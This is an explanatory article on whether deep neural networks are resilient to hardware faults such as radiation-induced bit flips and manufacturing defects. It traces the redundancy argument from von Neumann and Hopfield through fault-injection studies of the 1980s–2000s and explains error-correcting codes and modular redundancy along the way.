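# Are deep neural networks resilient to hardware faults? The argument from redundancy and the evidence against it

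## How hardware faults reach a neural network

A deep neural network is a program that uses a long series of multiplications and additions to turn an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the name of the object in it. The chips that carry out this arithmetic occasionally make errors. A stray particle can turn a stored 0 into a 1, and a worn or badly made circuit can multiply two numbers incorrectly. A network is resilient to hardware faults to the degree that its output stays correct when they occur. Resilience matters most where a machine acts on the output before anyone can check it, as in cars and some medical devices.

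In *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications*, Li, Hari and colleagues (2025) look back on experiments they published in 2017. They recall a general belief that neural networks were largely safe from hardware faults because they tolerate small changes in their values. Most of the faults in their experiments did no harm, but a single one could be enough to change a prediction. Both results are easier to understand with some knowledge of what a network computes and what kind of chip it runs on.

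### A small image classifier

The example here is ConvNet, chosen for its simplicity from the networks in the original study, *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep Learning Neural Network (DNN) Accelerators and Applications* (Li, Hari and colleagues, 2017). It sorts small photographs into ten classes, including trucks and birds.

ConvNet has five layers, or stages of calculation. Each layer takes in a set of numbers and passes on another set, called activations. To produce one activation, the network multiplies each incoming number by a weight, a value learned in training, and adds up the products. For example, if the incoming numbers are 0.5, 1.0 and 2.0 and the weights are 0.4, −0.6 and 0.1, the sum is 0.2 − 0.6 + 0.2 = −0.2. (A real sum has many more terms.) The network then applies an activation function to the sum. ConvNet uses ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative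 numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged, so the next layer receives 0 instead of −0.2.

The first three layers are convolutional. Each slides small grids of weights across the image and computes a weighted sum at every position, so the same few weights detect the same visual feature wherever it occurs. Pooling steps in between shrink the result by keeping only the largest activation in each small patch. The last two layers are fully connected, so every incoming activation contributes to every outgoing one. The network outputs ten confidence scores, one per class, and its answer is the class with the highest score.

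Training sets the network's weights by adjusting them over many labelled examples until its answers are mostly right. Inference means running the trained network on new images with the weights fixed. Training is slow and usually happens once, whereas a car's camera system would run inference repeatedly while the car is moving.

### The chip that does the arithmetic

An accelerator is a chip, or part of one, built to do these multiplications and additions in parallel. The sums within a layer are nearly independent, so thousands of small units can compute them at once. Each unit has a multiplier and an adder, which together perform a step called a multiply-accumulate. The weights and the image start in main memory, which is on separate chips. They then move to a large buffer on the accelerator and from there to small buffers beside the units, because the calculation reuses the same numbers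 and fetching them from main memory each time would be slow. Inside the units, tiny circuits called latches and flip-flops hold the bits of a number from one tick of the chip's clock to the next.

*Characterizing Soft-Error Resiliency in Arm's Ethos-U55 Embedded Machine Learning Accelerator* (Tyagi, Jeyapaul and colleagues, 2024) describes a commercial accelerator that chipmakers put into wearables, security cameras and medical devices. Besides its array of multiply-accumulate units and its shared buffer, the Ethos-U55 has a controller that moves data in from external memory, a decoder that unpacks the weights, a unit that applies functions such as ReLU, and a central controller that controls what goes where and when. A fault can strike any of these parts, including those that do no arithmetic.

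Larger networks commonly run on graphics processors (GPUs), which also contain many parallel units. Few of these chips were designed with safety in mind. According to *Improving AI reliability for space and safety-critical applications* (Oliver, 2024), only commercial chips can run deep networks at speed, and a dedicated fault-tolerant chip of comparable power would be extremely difficult and costly to design.

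### Where faults come from

A fault is a physical disturbance or defect in the hardware. The classic source is cosmic radiation. Particles from space hit the upper atmosphere and set off showers of other particles, and most of those that reach the ground with enough energy to upset a chip are neutrons. In New York, about 14 of these neutrons cross each square centimetre every hour, and the rate is about 300 times higher at an airliner's cruising altitude. A neutron has no electric charge, but when it hits an atomic nucleus inside the chip, it can release charged fragments that can flip a bit. Tyagi and colleagues describe two ways this happens. The particle may disturb a flip-flop directly, or it may cause a brief voltage glitch in the logic gates, which has an effect only if a flip-flop captures it.

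The best-known recent scare of this kind, which involved no neural network, began on 30 October 2025, when a JetBlue Airbus A320 suffered an upset at 35,000 feet that left 18 passengers and four flight attendants with minor injuries. A month later, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation may corrupt data critical to flight controls, and asked airlines to protect a significant number of A320-family aircraft immediately. Dewi Daniels, writing for the Safety-Critical Systems Club, reports that Airbus had found that a recent software release for one flight-control computer was susceptible to single flipped bits. In Astronomy's *Did solar radiation ground 6,000 planes?*, the space physicist Matthew Owens cautioned that nobody yet knew whether a particle had caused the JetBlue upset.

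Low voltage can produce wrong values without any radiation. A signal must pass through the logic gates within the time set by the clock. At a lower voltage it travels more slowly, so a flip-flop may capture a bit before the right value has arrived. Designers knowingly accept this risk when they lower the voltage to save power, as *Accuracy Tolerant Neural Networks Under Aggressive Power Optimization* points out, but the supply voltage can also drop briefly by itself. *READ* (2023) adds temperature, ageing and small manufacturing variations to the causes of these timing errors. The errors usually hit a number's most significant bit, which affects its value the most, so they do more damage than their frequency suggests.

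Other faults are present from manufacture or develop with use. A manufacturing defect can leave one bit of a circuit stuck at 0 or 1 regardless of the calculation. *High-level Modeling of Manufacturing Faults in Deep Neural Network Accelerators* (2020) models such defects in individual bits of the multipliers and adders in a small array. Circuits also degrade with use. Gnad, Gotthard and colleagues, in *Reliability and Security of AI Hardware*, list wear-out, premature ageing and electromigration, in which the current slowly displaces the metal of the wires. Meta (2025), which runs large fleets of AI chips, reports devices that began to miscalculate only after months of service, and defects that come and go with voltage, clock frequency, temperature and the particular numbers in the calculation. Meta puts silent miscalculation at about one fault per thousand devices, compared with a historical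 rate of one per million for bits flipped by radiation. The company gives no period for either rate, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that defective silicon is a bigger worry than radiation in a data centre.

People can also cause faults deliberately. In the Rowhammer attack, a program reads certain rows of main memory so frequently that charge leaks from neighbouring rows and flips bits in data the program has no permission to change.

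These causes can produce soft errors or permanent faults. A soft error is a wrong value that a passing disturbance leaves in an undamaged circuit, which works normally again once the correct value is written back. A permanent fault is a lasting defect that can corrupt every computation passing through the damaged spot. A soft error can also persist. If a neutron flips a bit in one of ConvNet's stored weights, the chip is unharmed, but the network will use the wrong weight on every image until something reloads it.

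### From a flipped bit to a wrong answer

Reliability engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures, using the standard definitions by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*. A fault is the cause of an error, such as a particle strike or a stuck circuit. An error is the resulting wrong value inside the system. A failure occurs when the system delivers incorrect service to a person or another system that relies on it. Faults don't always lead to errors, or errors to failures. A bit stuck at 1 causes no error as long as the correct value is 1, and many errors disappear before they affect anything outside the system.

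How far a bit flip moves a number depends on which bit it hits and on the number format. In the worked example, the activation has weights of 0.4, −0.6 and 0.1. If a neutron strikes a latch in one multiplier and flips the sign bit of the first weight, this one sum uses −0.4 and comes to −0.2 − 0.6 + 0.2 = −0.6 instead of −0.2. ReLU turns both results into 0, so the error disappears before it affects the output, which is called masking.

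If the same strike hits the second weight instead, the sum becomes 0.2 + 0.6 + 0.2 = 1.0, and ReLU lets it through. Pooling can still remove the error. If a neighbouring activation in the patch is 1.7, pooling forwards only the 1.7 and discards the wrong value. If the neighbours are all smaller than 1.0, the wrong value passes to the next layer and enters many new sums.

An error that reaches the network's output changes the confidence scores. This is a silent data corruption, a wrong result with no crash or warning. Gnad and colleagues divide these corruptions into tolerable and critical ones. If the score for "truck" drops from 0.90 to 0.85 but "truck" still ranks first, the corruption is tolerable. If "bird" overtakes it, the corruption is critical because the classification has changed. A fault can also make the program crash or hang, though a flipped weight seldom does this and a fault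 in a controller is a more likely cause. A crash is dangerous in a moving car, but it is easy to detect, and the rest of the system can restart the program or switch to a backup.

The line between tolerable and critical faults is partly a choice. Comparing the faulty output with the correct one bit by bit works for an ordinary program but would be misleading for a classifier, so Li and colleagues used several criteria in 2017. One counts a fault as critical if the top-ranked class differs from that of a fault-free run. A more lenient one requires the new top class to be outside the fault-free run's top five, and two others are based on shifts of more than 10% or 20% in the top confidence score. ConvNet has only ten classes, so it rarely fails the top-five test because a wrong answer is likely to be among the five anyway, but its confidence scores change easily. A system that brakes only above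 a certain confidence might therefore behave wrongly even if the label is unchanged. Language models and image generators have no single label to compare, and in 2024 Tyagi and colleagues called the right definition of a critical fault for them an open question.

Whether a wrong output counts as a failure or only an error also depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. Li and colleagues describe a car whose network, after a soft error, labels an oncoming truck as a bird, so the car may brake too late. They repeatedly found trucks misclassified in their fault injections, in which they deliberately corrupted values to see the effect on the output, but the collision is hypothetical. The wrong label is a failure of the classifier but only an error within the car as a whole, because a radar or the next camera image may still correct it.

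Avižienis and colleagues give two reasons why an error may never cause a failure. The system may overwrite the erroneous value or never use it, as with ReLU and pooling. The system may also contain redundancy, which they note can be unintentional because it is hard to build a system without any. A network with more weights than its task requires seems like a good candidate for unintentional redundancy.

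### Measuring failures and guarding against them

The usual unit for failure rates is FIT (failures in time), the number of failures per billion hours of operation. A limit of ten FIT, found in car-safety standards, means one failure in 100 million hours. For a single machine running continuously, that is more than 11,000 years, but a fleet of a million cars that each drive one hour a day would have a failure about every 100 days.

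Li and colleagues estimate the rate for an accelerator by adding up its components:

FIT = Σ (raw fault rate per megabit × size in megabits × probability that a fault corrupts the result)

One estimate of the raw rate, for a particular set of chips, is about 20.5 bit flips per megabit per billion hours. A 784-kilobyte buffer holds roughly 6 megabits, so it would suffer about 125 flips in that time. If one flip in a hundred changed the classification (a figure chosen only for illustration), the buffer would contribute a little over 1 FIT, or one failure per billion hours. The network's resilience determines the fraction of flips that change the classification. Some studies also count crashes in the total, so one has to check what each study includes before comparing their figures.

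The most common protection for memory is an error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits alongside the data. The simplest related scheme adds a single parity bit, chosen so that the total number of 1s is even. If one bit flips, the number becomes odd, which reveals the error but not its location. An ECC uses several parity bits, which check overlapping groups of bits. In the smallest textbook version, three parity bits protect four data bits. The bits are numbered 1 to 7, the checks are numbered 1, 2 and 4, and each bit belongs to the groups whose check numbers add up to its position. If bit 6 flips, checks 2 and 4 fail while check 1 passes, and 2 + 4 gives the position to repair. Server memory typically adds 8 parity bits to every 64 data bits, enough to correct one flipped bit and detect two.

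ECC checks whether the data read from memory matches what was written. If a faulty multiplier produces a wrong product, the memory stores that product with matching check bits, so ECC does not detect the error. Gnad and colleagues mention that ECC also leaves certain registers, buffers and local memories in GPUs unprotected.

Modular redundancy protects a computation by running independent copies of it. With two copies, a mismatch reveals an error, and the system can repeat the work. With three, the system can take a majority vote. If a particle strikes one of three multipliers and they return 0.2, 0.2 and −0.2, the voter passes on 0.2 and the computation continues without a pause. Voting requires three copies of the hardware, and the copies must be truly independent. Three multipliers that read the same corrupted weight will all return the same wrong product, so designers often combine voting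 with error-correcting codes (ECC).

### Other reasons for a wrong answer

Voting among redundant chips cannot correct errors that a network would make on working hardware. A poorly trained ConvNet may mistake a truck for a bird on a fault-free chip, and so may a well-trained one if fog hides the truck or someone has altered the image to mislead it. A software bug can have the same effect, and Avižienis and colleagues class it as a development fault, made by people, rather than a physical fault. In all these cases the hardware correctly runs the program with the given weights, so a second working chip would give the same wrong answer. Rowhammer is a borderline case because an attacker causes it deliberately, which makes it a security problem, but the bit flip is as physical as one caused by a neutron.

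Experiments on hardware faults compare a network's output with what the same network produces for the same image without the fault, whether or not the fault-free output is correct. A flipped bit that changed a mistaken "bird" to a correct "truck" would therefore count as a critical corruption.

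## The argument that distributed storage makes networks resilient

Engineers who expected neural networks to survive hardware faults rarely gave their reasons in full. Put together, the reasons form an argument with five premises:

1. A fault changes a number by a limited amount.
2. It changes only one number, or a few.
3. Training spreads what the network learns over many weights, so no single weight matters much.
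4. Later layers absorb most of the error that remains, through steps such as ReLU, pooling and the final ranking of the classes.
5. The wrong predictions left over are rare enough for the application.

If all the premises are true, a flipped bit slightly changes a few weighted sums, the change shrinks on its way to the output, and too few predictions change to matter. But the premises are largely independent. Over-parameterisation (having more weights than the task needs) mainly supports the third premise. How far a flipped bit moves a number depends on the number format, and how many numbers a fault corrupts depends on the chip. The acceptable rate of wrong predictions depends on the application, and is far higher for a program that sorts holiday photographs than for a car's braking system.

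### The analogy with the brain

The belief began with biology. Segee (1992), in *Characterizing and improving the fault tolerance of artificial neural networks*, summarised the usual reasoning: brains tolerate the loss of individual neurons, artificial networks are strongly analogous to brains, and so artificial networks must be inherently fault-tolerant too. (Segee's own experiments on small networks led him to reject the conclusion.)

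The observation about brains is sound, but it concerns neurons that die and fall silent. Even a neuron that misfires can fire only so fast. In the 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann estimated that a neuron fires perhaps 10 times per second on average and about 200 times at most, so on his figures a neuron stuck at its maximum rate would send a signal about twenty times too strong. A corrupted number in a computer can be wrong by a much larger factor.

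In *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units*, the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch recalls that he and Walter Pitts had published a warning about this fifteen years earlier. They advised designing networks of neurons so that small disturbances in excitation, thresholds and local connections would hardly affect the main functions. Their advice did not cover larger disturbances. McCulloch adds that von Neumann took the warning seriously, and that it led to his famous work on reliability.

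### Von Neumann's reliable machine

In his 1952 lectures, published in 1956 as *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, von Neumann asked whether a machine made of unreliable parts could be reliable as a whole. His parts are idealised neurons that are either on or off, and each one misfires with a fixed probability ε, independently of the rest.

His first method was to build three copies of a circuit and take the majority answer. Suppose each copy is wrong with probability η, independently of the others, and the component that takes the vote misfires with probability ε. At least two copies are wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³, so the final answer is wrong with probability

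ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

If three copies of a signal are each wrong 5% of the time and the voter misfires 0.1% of the time, the output is wrong about 0.8% of the time. When the three inputs carry different signals, an error in any of them may spoil the output. The upper limit on the error probability is then ε + 3η, where ε is the voter's error rate and η is the error rate of each input, or 15.1% with the same figures. Errors therefore tend to accumulate in ordinary computation, and voting among copies reduces them again.

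Voting at every step required far too many components, because their number roughly tripled with each further step of the calculation. For a calculation of 160 steps, a length von Neumann did not consider excessive, the machine would need more components than the supposed number of electrons in the universe.

His second method carried each signal on a large bundle of wires. If at least 93% of the wires were on, the bundle meant "yes", and if at most 7% were on, it meant "no". Anything in between counted as a malfunction. Each operation could push more wires into the wrong state, so a restoring stage then drove the bundle back towards all on or all off. With components that misfired once in 200 operations, a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would need bundles of about 14,000 wires to run for eight hours between errors.

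Von Neumann called this impractical for the technology of his day. He thought the number of parts might be reasonable for a nervous system, but he wrote that the answer to whether real nervous systems work this way "is not clear cut". He also conceded that a constant probability of misfiring was unrealistic. According to McCulloch, he was unhappy with his findings because acceptable reliability required better neurons than he could expect in real brains.

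The lectures prove that a machine made of unreliable parts can be reliable if its designer copies every signal and restores it after every step. They give no reason to think that a network is reliable just because it is large.

### Hopfield's memory and graceful degradation

Thirty years later, the physicist John Hopfield's *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (1982) described a network that tolerated damage without voting. It stores patterns of 0s and 1s, with one neuron for each digit. Storing a pattern adds 1 to the connection between each pair of neurons with the same digit and subtracts 1 from the connection between each pair with different digits. All the patterns share the same connections, so after ten patterns each connection has a strength between −10 and 10. To recall a pattern, the network starts from an incomplete or partly wrong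 version of it. Each neuron repeatedly adds up the strengths of its connections from neurons set to 1, then switches to 1 if the sum is above zero and to 0 if it is below.

In Hopfield's model, a missing connection does little harm. When a network of 100 neurons holds ten patterns, the pattern being recalled pushes each neuron's summed input in the right direction by about 50 on average. The other nine patterns add interference of about 21 in either direction. Losing one connection changes the sum by at most 10, and typically by about 3. Hopfield concluded that the network's failure is "soft", with the error rate rising slowly as more connections fail. He expected chips built on this model to be much less sensitive to failed elements than normal circuits, though wasteful of gates.

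This supports the premise that no single weight matters much. But the model limits the size of an error, because a neuron can only send 0 or 1 and Hopfield's calculation treats a failed connection as absent. A connection with a strength of 1,000 would overwhelm the 50 on which recall depends.

The best-known statement of the belief came from psychology. In *Parallel Distributed Processing*, a two-volume work on neural network models of the mind, Rumelhart and McClelland (1986) inferred from studies of brain damage that no single neuron is essential to any cognitive process. Performance declines gradually as the damage spreads, which they called graceful degradation. They contrasted this with conventional programs, where the failure of a single step can be catastrophic, and described graceful degradation as "a natural performance characteristic of PDP models". They attributed this reliability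 to the stable average behaviour of large numbers of units. They also assumed that the units exchange "simple, signed numbers of limited precision", which describes a neuron's signal better than a computer's 32-bit number.

Another chapter of the same work, *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986), explains how memories can share connections without destroying one another. Each connection helps to store many patterns, so nobody can point to the place that holds a particular memory. Learning adds a new memory by changing a very large number of weights very slightly. These changes add up in favour of the new pattern, while their effects on unrelated patterns mostly cancel because some help and others hinder. This reasoning doesn't carry over to a hardware fault that makes one very large change to one weight, because there are no other changes to cancel its effect.

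In *Analysis of Fault Tolerance in Artificial Neural Networks*, Piuri (2001) drew a less reassuring conclusion from distributed storage. He described computation and information in a network as "holographically distributed", and argued that an error in one neuron or weight therefore affects the whole computation, even if it doesn't usually destroy any part of it completely. Conventional fault-tolerant designs try to confine an error to the part where it began, which is hard in a network where every part contributes to everything. Piuri also criticised a series of earlier methods for making networks more fault-tolerant because they all assumed that errors would be small, which is not generally true of digital hardware.

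### Pruning, dropout and low-precision arithmetic

Later research on deep learning found further evidence that networks have more weights than they need. Pruning removes weights from a trained network, usually those closest to zero, and then trains the remaining ones a little longer to recover any lost accuracy. Large image classifiers can often lose more than half their weights this way and work about as well as before. Dropout switches off a random selection of neurons, often half of those in a layer, for each training example. This discourages the network from depending on any particular neuron.

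Networks also work with low-precision weights. Training commonly uses 32-bit numbers, but many trained networks classify almost as well with 8-bit weights. Hopfield had earlier replaced every connection strength in a 100-neuron network with +1 or −1. The network then made about as many errors with nine stored patterns as the original did with twelve.

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Special Session*, list several ways in which designers have used networks' tolerance of errors to save energy or memory, including using low-precision numbers, running the chip at a lower voltage and refreshing its main memory less often. They attribute this tolerance mainly to activation functions, pooling and the ranking of outputs, so their explanation relies more on later layers absorbing errors than on the sharing of work among weights. They also warn that this tolerance does not guarantee protection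 against hardware faults.

The computer architect Olivier Temam went furthest in applying this belief to chips. According to the abstract of his December 2012 talk (Technion, 2012), a single faulty transistor can wreck most custom circuits, whereas neural networks are "inherently error-tolerant algorithms". Temam expected transient faults and permanent defects to become more common, and proposed neural network accelerators as chips that could cope with them. He had early designs, one of which had already gone to the manufacturer.

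However, an error-tolerant algorithm doesn't necessarily make a chip defect-tolerant, because spare weights don't protect an accelerator's controllers and decoders. Some engineers also count a network as resilient because they can retrain it on a damaged chip until its weights make up for the defect. This can work for permanent faults, but the network must be retrained for each chip because each has its own pattern of defects. Retraining doesn't help against a particle strike, which may change a prediction within a fraction of a second.

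### A missing weight and a wrong weight

Surviving pruning or dropout is different from surviving a hardware fault. Pruning removes weights chosen because they contribute little, and further training repairs some of the damage. Dropout removes neurons at random, but it does so throughout training, so the network adapts to the gaps. A particle strike also hits at random, but usually in a network that has not been trained with that kind of damage. Most importantly, pruning and dropout replace a value with zero, whereas a bit flip changes it to another number, which may be large.

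The value a fault writes to a weight matters more than which weight it hits. Suppose half of a network's weights could be removed without affecting accuracy. A random fault will then hit one of these expendable weights half of the time. If it changes the weight to 1,000, the network multiplies an activation by 1,000, just as it would if the original weight had been important, so the fault can still do great harm.

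El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2019), in *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in The Continuous Limit*, work out how much sharing helps when failed neurons output zero. They chose this kind of failure because it is typical of brains and of neuromorphic chips, which have a physical component for each neuron. Their most robust network simply averages n inputs:

y = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n

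Suppose every input is 1 and each one fails independently with probability p. The averaging network's output then falls by p on average, and the variance of the error is about p/n, so it shrinks as the network grows. The least robust network uses only x₁. Its output also falls by p on average, but the variance stays at about p however many inputs there are. For n = 100 and p = 0.001, the standard deviation of the error is about 0.003 for the averaging network and about 0.03, ten times as large, for the other.

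This advantage disappears if a weight becomes very large instead of zero. The table shows a neuron that adds up equal contributions from 10 or 1,000 weights, with every incoming activation equal to 1.

| Weights | Correct sum | Sum with one weight missing | Sum with one weight turned into 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 weights of 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1,000.9 |
| 1,000 weights of 0.001 | 1 | 0.999 | 1,000.999 |

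If a network has a hundred times as many weights, losing one does a hundredth of the harm, but corrupting one does as much harm as before. More weights also mean more faults. In the FIT formula that Li and colleagues use, the number of raw faults is proportional to the size of the memory, so adding weights can increase the risk unless the chance that each fault does harm falls by at least the same factor.

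Networks' tolerance of low-precision arithmetic is weak evidence of resilience to hardware faults for a similar reason. Suppose the 256 possible values of an 8-bit weight are evenly spaced from −1 to just under 1. Rounding to the nearest value changes a weight by at most about 0.004, and since some weights go up and others down, the changes largely cancel in a long sum. Flipping the highest bit of one weight changes it by 1, which is 256 times the largest rounding change, and no other change offsets it.

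The argument still holds for the many faults that change a number only slightly. Pruning, dropout and rounding show that networks can tolerate missing values and small errors. Whether networks also tolerate hardware faults depends on how often a fault produces a large value and how later layers process it.

### Spare weights and spare copies

Over-parameterisation and modular redundancy are both forms of redundancy, but they protect against different things. With modular redundancy, if one of three copies of the neuron in the table returns 1,000.9 and the other two return 1, the voter passes on 1. The size of the error makes no difference because the voter discards the wrong result.

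The weights in a network are not copies of one another, so comparing them can't reveal which one is wrong. The network also adds up all of their contributions, including the corrupted one. Even real copies give poor protection if the system adds or averages them. If a fault changes one of three copies of the value 1 to 1,000.9, their average is about 334, while their median, or middle value, is still 1. El-Mhamdi and colleagues note that averaging copies of a network takes exponentially more redundancy than using the median.

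A trained network also has no equivalent of von Neumann's restoring stage for its weights. Gács (1986), who also studied reliable computation with unreliable parts, wrote that stored information decays during a computation and "therefore must be actively maintained". Inference only reads the weights, so it does not correct errors in them.

Voting is also limited by the reliability of the voter. Von Neumann pointed out that a machine whose answer comes from a single final component can't be more reliable than that component.

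A classifier can have both kinds of redundancy. Liu and colleagues describe a design that replaces one large network with several small ones running in parallel and a voter that compares their scores. Together the small networks can be about as accurate as a large one, and because each is much smaller, the design needs far fewer resources than three copies of the large network.

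## How the claim was tested, from 1989 to 2024

If the argument from redundancy is right, a trained network's output should hardly change when one weight or neuron is faulty. Researchers began testing this in the late 1980s because they wanted to build networks directly in silicon, sometimes across a whole wafer, and a circuit of that size almost always contains defects. May and Hammerstrom (1988), in *Fault Simulation of a Wafer-Scale Integrated Neural Network*, studied such defects but assumed that networks degrade gracefully, which others disputed within a year.

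### Associative memories

Nijhuis and Spaanenburg (1989), in *Fault tolerance of neural associative memories*, examined how fabrication faults and hardware limitations affect memories with Hopfield's layout. They concluded that neural structures are "not by definition fault tolerant", and that their tolerance depends heavily on the assumed fault and on the stored information. Hopfield's arithmetic suggests two reasons for this dependence. The margin that absorbs a missing connection may be too small for a connection stuck at a high value. The margin also shrinks when the stored patterns resemble one another, because their interference no longer cancels.

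*Operational Fault Tolerance of CMAC Networks* (Carter, Rudolph and Nucci, 1989) compared the effects of lost weights and saturated weights, which are stuck at an extreme value, in a CMAC network. A CMAC stores a function in a table of weights. Each input selects a fixed number of weights, C, and the output is their sum. Neighbouring inputs share most of their weights, so a larger C makes the network generalise more from one input to the next. Carter and colleagues found that more generalisation made the network less sensitive to lost weights but more sensitive to saturated ones.

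A made-up example shows how both can be true. Suppose the correct output is 1 everywhere and the selected weights contribute equally, so each weight is 0.25 when C = 4 and about 0.03 when C = 32. Losing a weight removes a quarter of the output when C = 4 and about 3% when C = 32. If the weight sticks at 1 instead, the output is too high by 0.75 at 4 neighbouring inputs when C = 4, and by 0.97 at 32 neighbouring inputs when C = 32.

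George Bolt, at the University of York, used the disputed question as the subtitle of a doctoral thesis, *Fault tolerance in artificial neural networks: are neural networks inherently fault tolerant?* (1992). Bolt had already tested one design, an associative memory called ADAM, by injecting faults singly and in combination. A 1991 paper on these tests, by Bolt, Austin and Morgan, opens with the remark that networks appear to be inherently fault tolerant, unlike conventional computers, which need redundancy. But *Operational fault tolerance of the ADAM neural network system* (Bolt, 1991) reports that ADAM's tolerance arises in much the same way as in modular redundancy. The designer had to provide at least 20 small units, with about three inputs each, to get it. Such a memory would very probably run for up to about 30,000 hours, or more than three years, before it began to degrade gracefully.

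There was also evidence in favour of the belief. *The capacity of associative memories with malfunctioning neurons* (1993) derives how many patterns a very large Hopfield memory of n neurons can hold when a fraction α of them malfunction:

capacity = (1 − α)² n / (4 log n)

With a tenth of the neurons broken, the memory keeps 0.9² = 81% of its capacity. The paper presents this as evidence that neural networks are fault tolerant. It is good evidence for this kind of memory, but it doesn't automatically apply to networks that learn their weights by trial and error, as ConvNet does.

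### A hundred neurons and a sine curve

Carter also supervised Segee's 1992 dissertation, which tested such networks. It quotes a strong version of the belief from a 1991 text, which asserts that networks are "extremely fault tolerant" and that a percentage of the neurons can fail without much effect. In a deliberately simple test, Segee trained networks with one input, one output and 100 neurons in between to compute the sine of the input. Training consisted of 100,000 passes through 30 examples evenly spaced between −6 and 6. Segee then set each weight to zero in turn and measured the root-mean-square error, which is a measure of the typical error over all the examples.

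Losing the single most critical weight raised the error by about 1.4 under the best of three training methods, and by about 2 and 2.8 under the other two. A network that always output 0 would have an error of about 0.707 on this task, so the damaged network did worse than that. Losing any one of quite a few other weights had the same effect. Removing several weights one at a time, each time choosing the most harmful, raised the error to many times the size of the function. Smaller disturbances did proportionally less harm, with a 10% change to a weight causing about a tenth of the damage of losing it.

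This result counts against the premise that training spreads knowledge over many weights. Setting a weight to zero is a mild fault, yet doing so to one weight in about two hundred could ruin the function. Segee gives two reasons. A few neurons may produce most of the output, or two neurons may make large, opposite contributions that nearly cancel. If one adds 3.0 to the output and another subtracts 2.5, their joint contribution is 0.5, but losing the first neuron leaves −2.5.

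Segee also tested pruning by removing the least relevant neurons during training until 30 of the 100 were left. The pruned network's fault tolerance did not differ significantly from that of an unpruned network that had started from the same weights. The network could therefore do without the 70 removed neurons, but they had not been protecting it from faults. Segee remarks that the network would have been more tolerant if training had put those neurons' weights to productive use.

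Segee also pointed out that averaging over faults can make a network look more resilient than it is, a problem that applies to every later study that reports an average. Suppose 5 of a network's 100 weights are critical, so that a random fault does serious harm 5% of the time. Adding 900 weights that do nothing lowers this to 0.5%, but the network computes exactly what it did before, and a fault in any of the same five weights still does serious harm. Since the larger network also has ten times as many faults, the number of harmful ones per year is unchanged. Segee therefore preferred to report the worst single fault.

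In the same dissertation, Segee repeated the experiment with a radial basis function network, in which each neuron responds only to inputs near its own centre, and found it far more fault-tolerant. Doubling the number of neurons from 100 to 200 roughly halved both the size of the weights and the harm from losing any one of them. Even when Segee removed many weights in the most harmful order, the network never did worse than one that always outputs 0. After Segee trained the network with neurons failing at random, losing any single weight either left the error unchanged or reduced it.

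Fault tolerance therefore seems to depend on whether the architecture and the training distribute the work across the network. *Limits to the fault-tolerance of a feedforward neural network with learning*, a study of character recognition, reached the similar conclusion that tolerant behaviour "must be activated by an appropriate learning scheme".

The task also matters, because a network that computes a sine has to get a number right, whereas a classifier only has to rank the correct class first. In *Relations between fault tolerance and internal representations for multi-layer perceptrons*, Emmerson and Damper (1992) observed that people often mentioned fault tolerance as an intrinsic property of networks but had seldom studied it directly. When they damaged networks in a pattern-recognition task the following year, they did see some graceful degradation, and networks with a hidden layer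 tolerated considerably more damage than those without one.

### Faulty connections and faulty neurons

Unlike a weight, which feeds only one neuron, a neuron may feed a whole layer. Clay and Sequin (1991), in *Limiting fault-induced output errors in ANNs*, pointed out that a hidden neuron can fail in ways that do much more harm than outputting 0. If a neuron should output 1, sticking at −1 reverses the sign of its contribution and causes twice the error of outputting 0.

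In *Complete and partial fault tolerance of feedforward neural nets* (1995), Dhananjay Phatak and Israel Koren asked how many spare neurons it would take to remove this risk. They copied the hidden neurons and used the next layer's weighted sum in place of a majority vote. If two copies should both output 1 but one sticks at −1, their sum is 0 and the next layer gets no signal from them. With three copies, the sum is 1 instead of 3, which at least has the right sign. Phatak and Koren proved that less than threefold redundancy cannot protect a network against every possible single fault. They also found that most networks need considerably more, so ordinary triplication with a majority vote is usually the better choice. Yet the same networks tolerated many single faults without any extra copies, and the first extra copy brought the largest improvement.

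Piuri's study, which the journal received in 1997 and published in 2001, is the most thorough of the early ones. Piuri trained networks of many sizes, most with three layers and some with five, to sort noisy patterns into six classes. The faults either added an error to the correct value or fixed the value regardless of the input, and both kinds gave practically identical results.

In Piuri's networks, a fault in a single connection had very little effect, and even several at once changed the classification little or not at all. A fault in a whole neuron led to high classification errors, "surprisingly so", in Piuri's words, given the general assumption of intrinsic tolerance. Connection faults do less harm because each disturbs only one weighted sum, which then passes through a sigmoid, an activation function that flattens out at both ends. If the sum already lies on a flat part, a moderate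 error barely changes the output. When a neuron is faulty, its output is itself wrong, so its sigmoid can't reduce the error, and that output enters every sum in the next layer. Faults in the output layer were the most harmful because no later neuron could reduce their effect.

Adding neurons didn't help consistently. Networks close to the minimum size were fragile, but the error rose again when the first two layers became very large. Piuri attributed this to the sensitivity of highly redundant networks. When Piuri stopped training once the classification error fell below 4%, the same faults did more damage than in fully trained networks.

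Piuri also retrained the damaged networks. Retraining repaired almost all the harm from a faulty connection, which was small to begin with. It repaired only part of the harm from a faulty neuron, and it could do little in the output layer, where each neuron stands for a class and no other neuron can replace it.

Some algebra explains the limit. Suppose a layer has H neurons and one of them fails. To hide the failure completely, the weights from the H − 1 survivors must change so that every neuron in the next layer receives the same sum as before. For each of those neurons, there is one equation per input class:

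Σ (change in weight × output of surviving neuron) = lost contribution

With six classes, an exact solution usually exists if there are at least six survivors, but usually not if there are five, because there are then more equations than unknowns. Piuri's equations treat each class as a single typical pattern, but a camera never takes quite the same picture twice, so in practice the repair is approximate even with plenty of survivors. Later layers can sometimes compensate for the remaining error, but Piuri found that case too complex to solve exactly.

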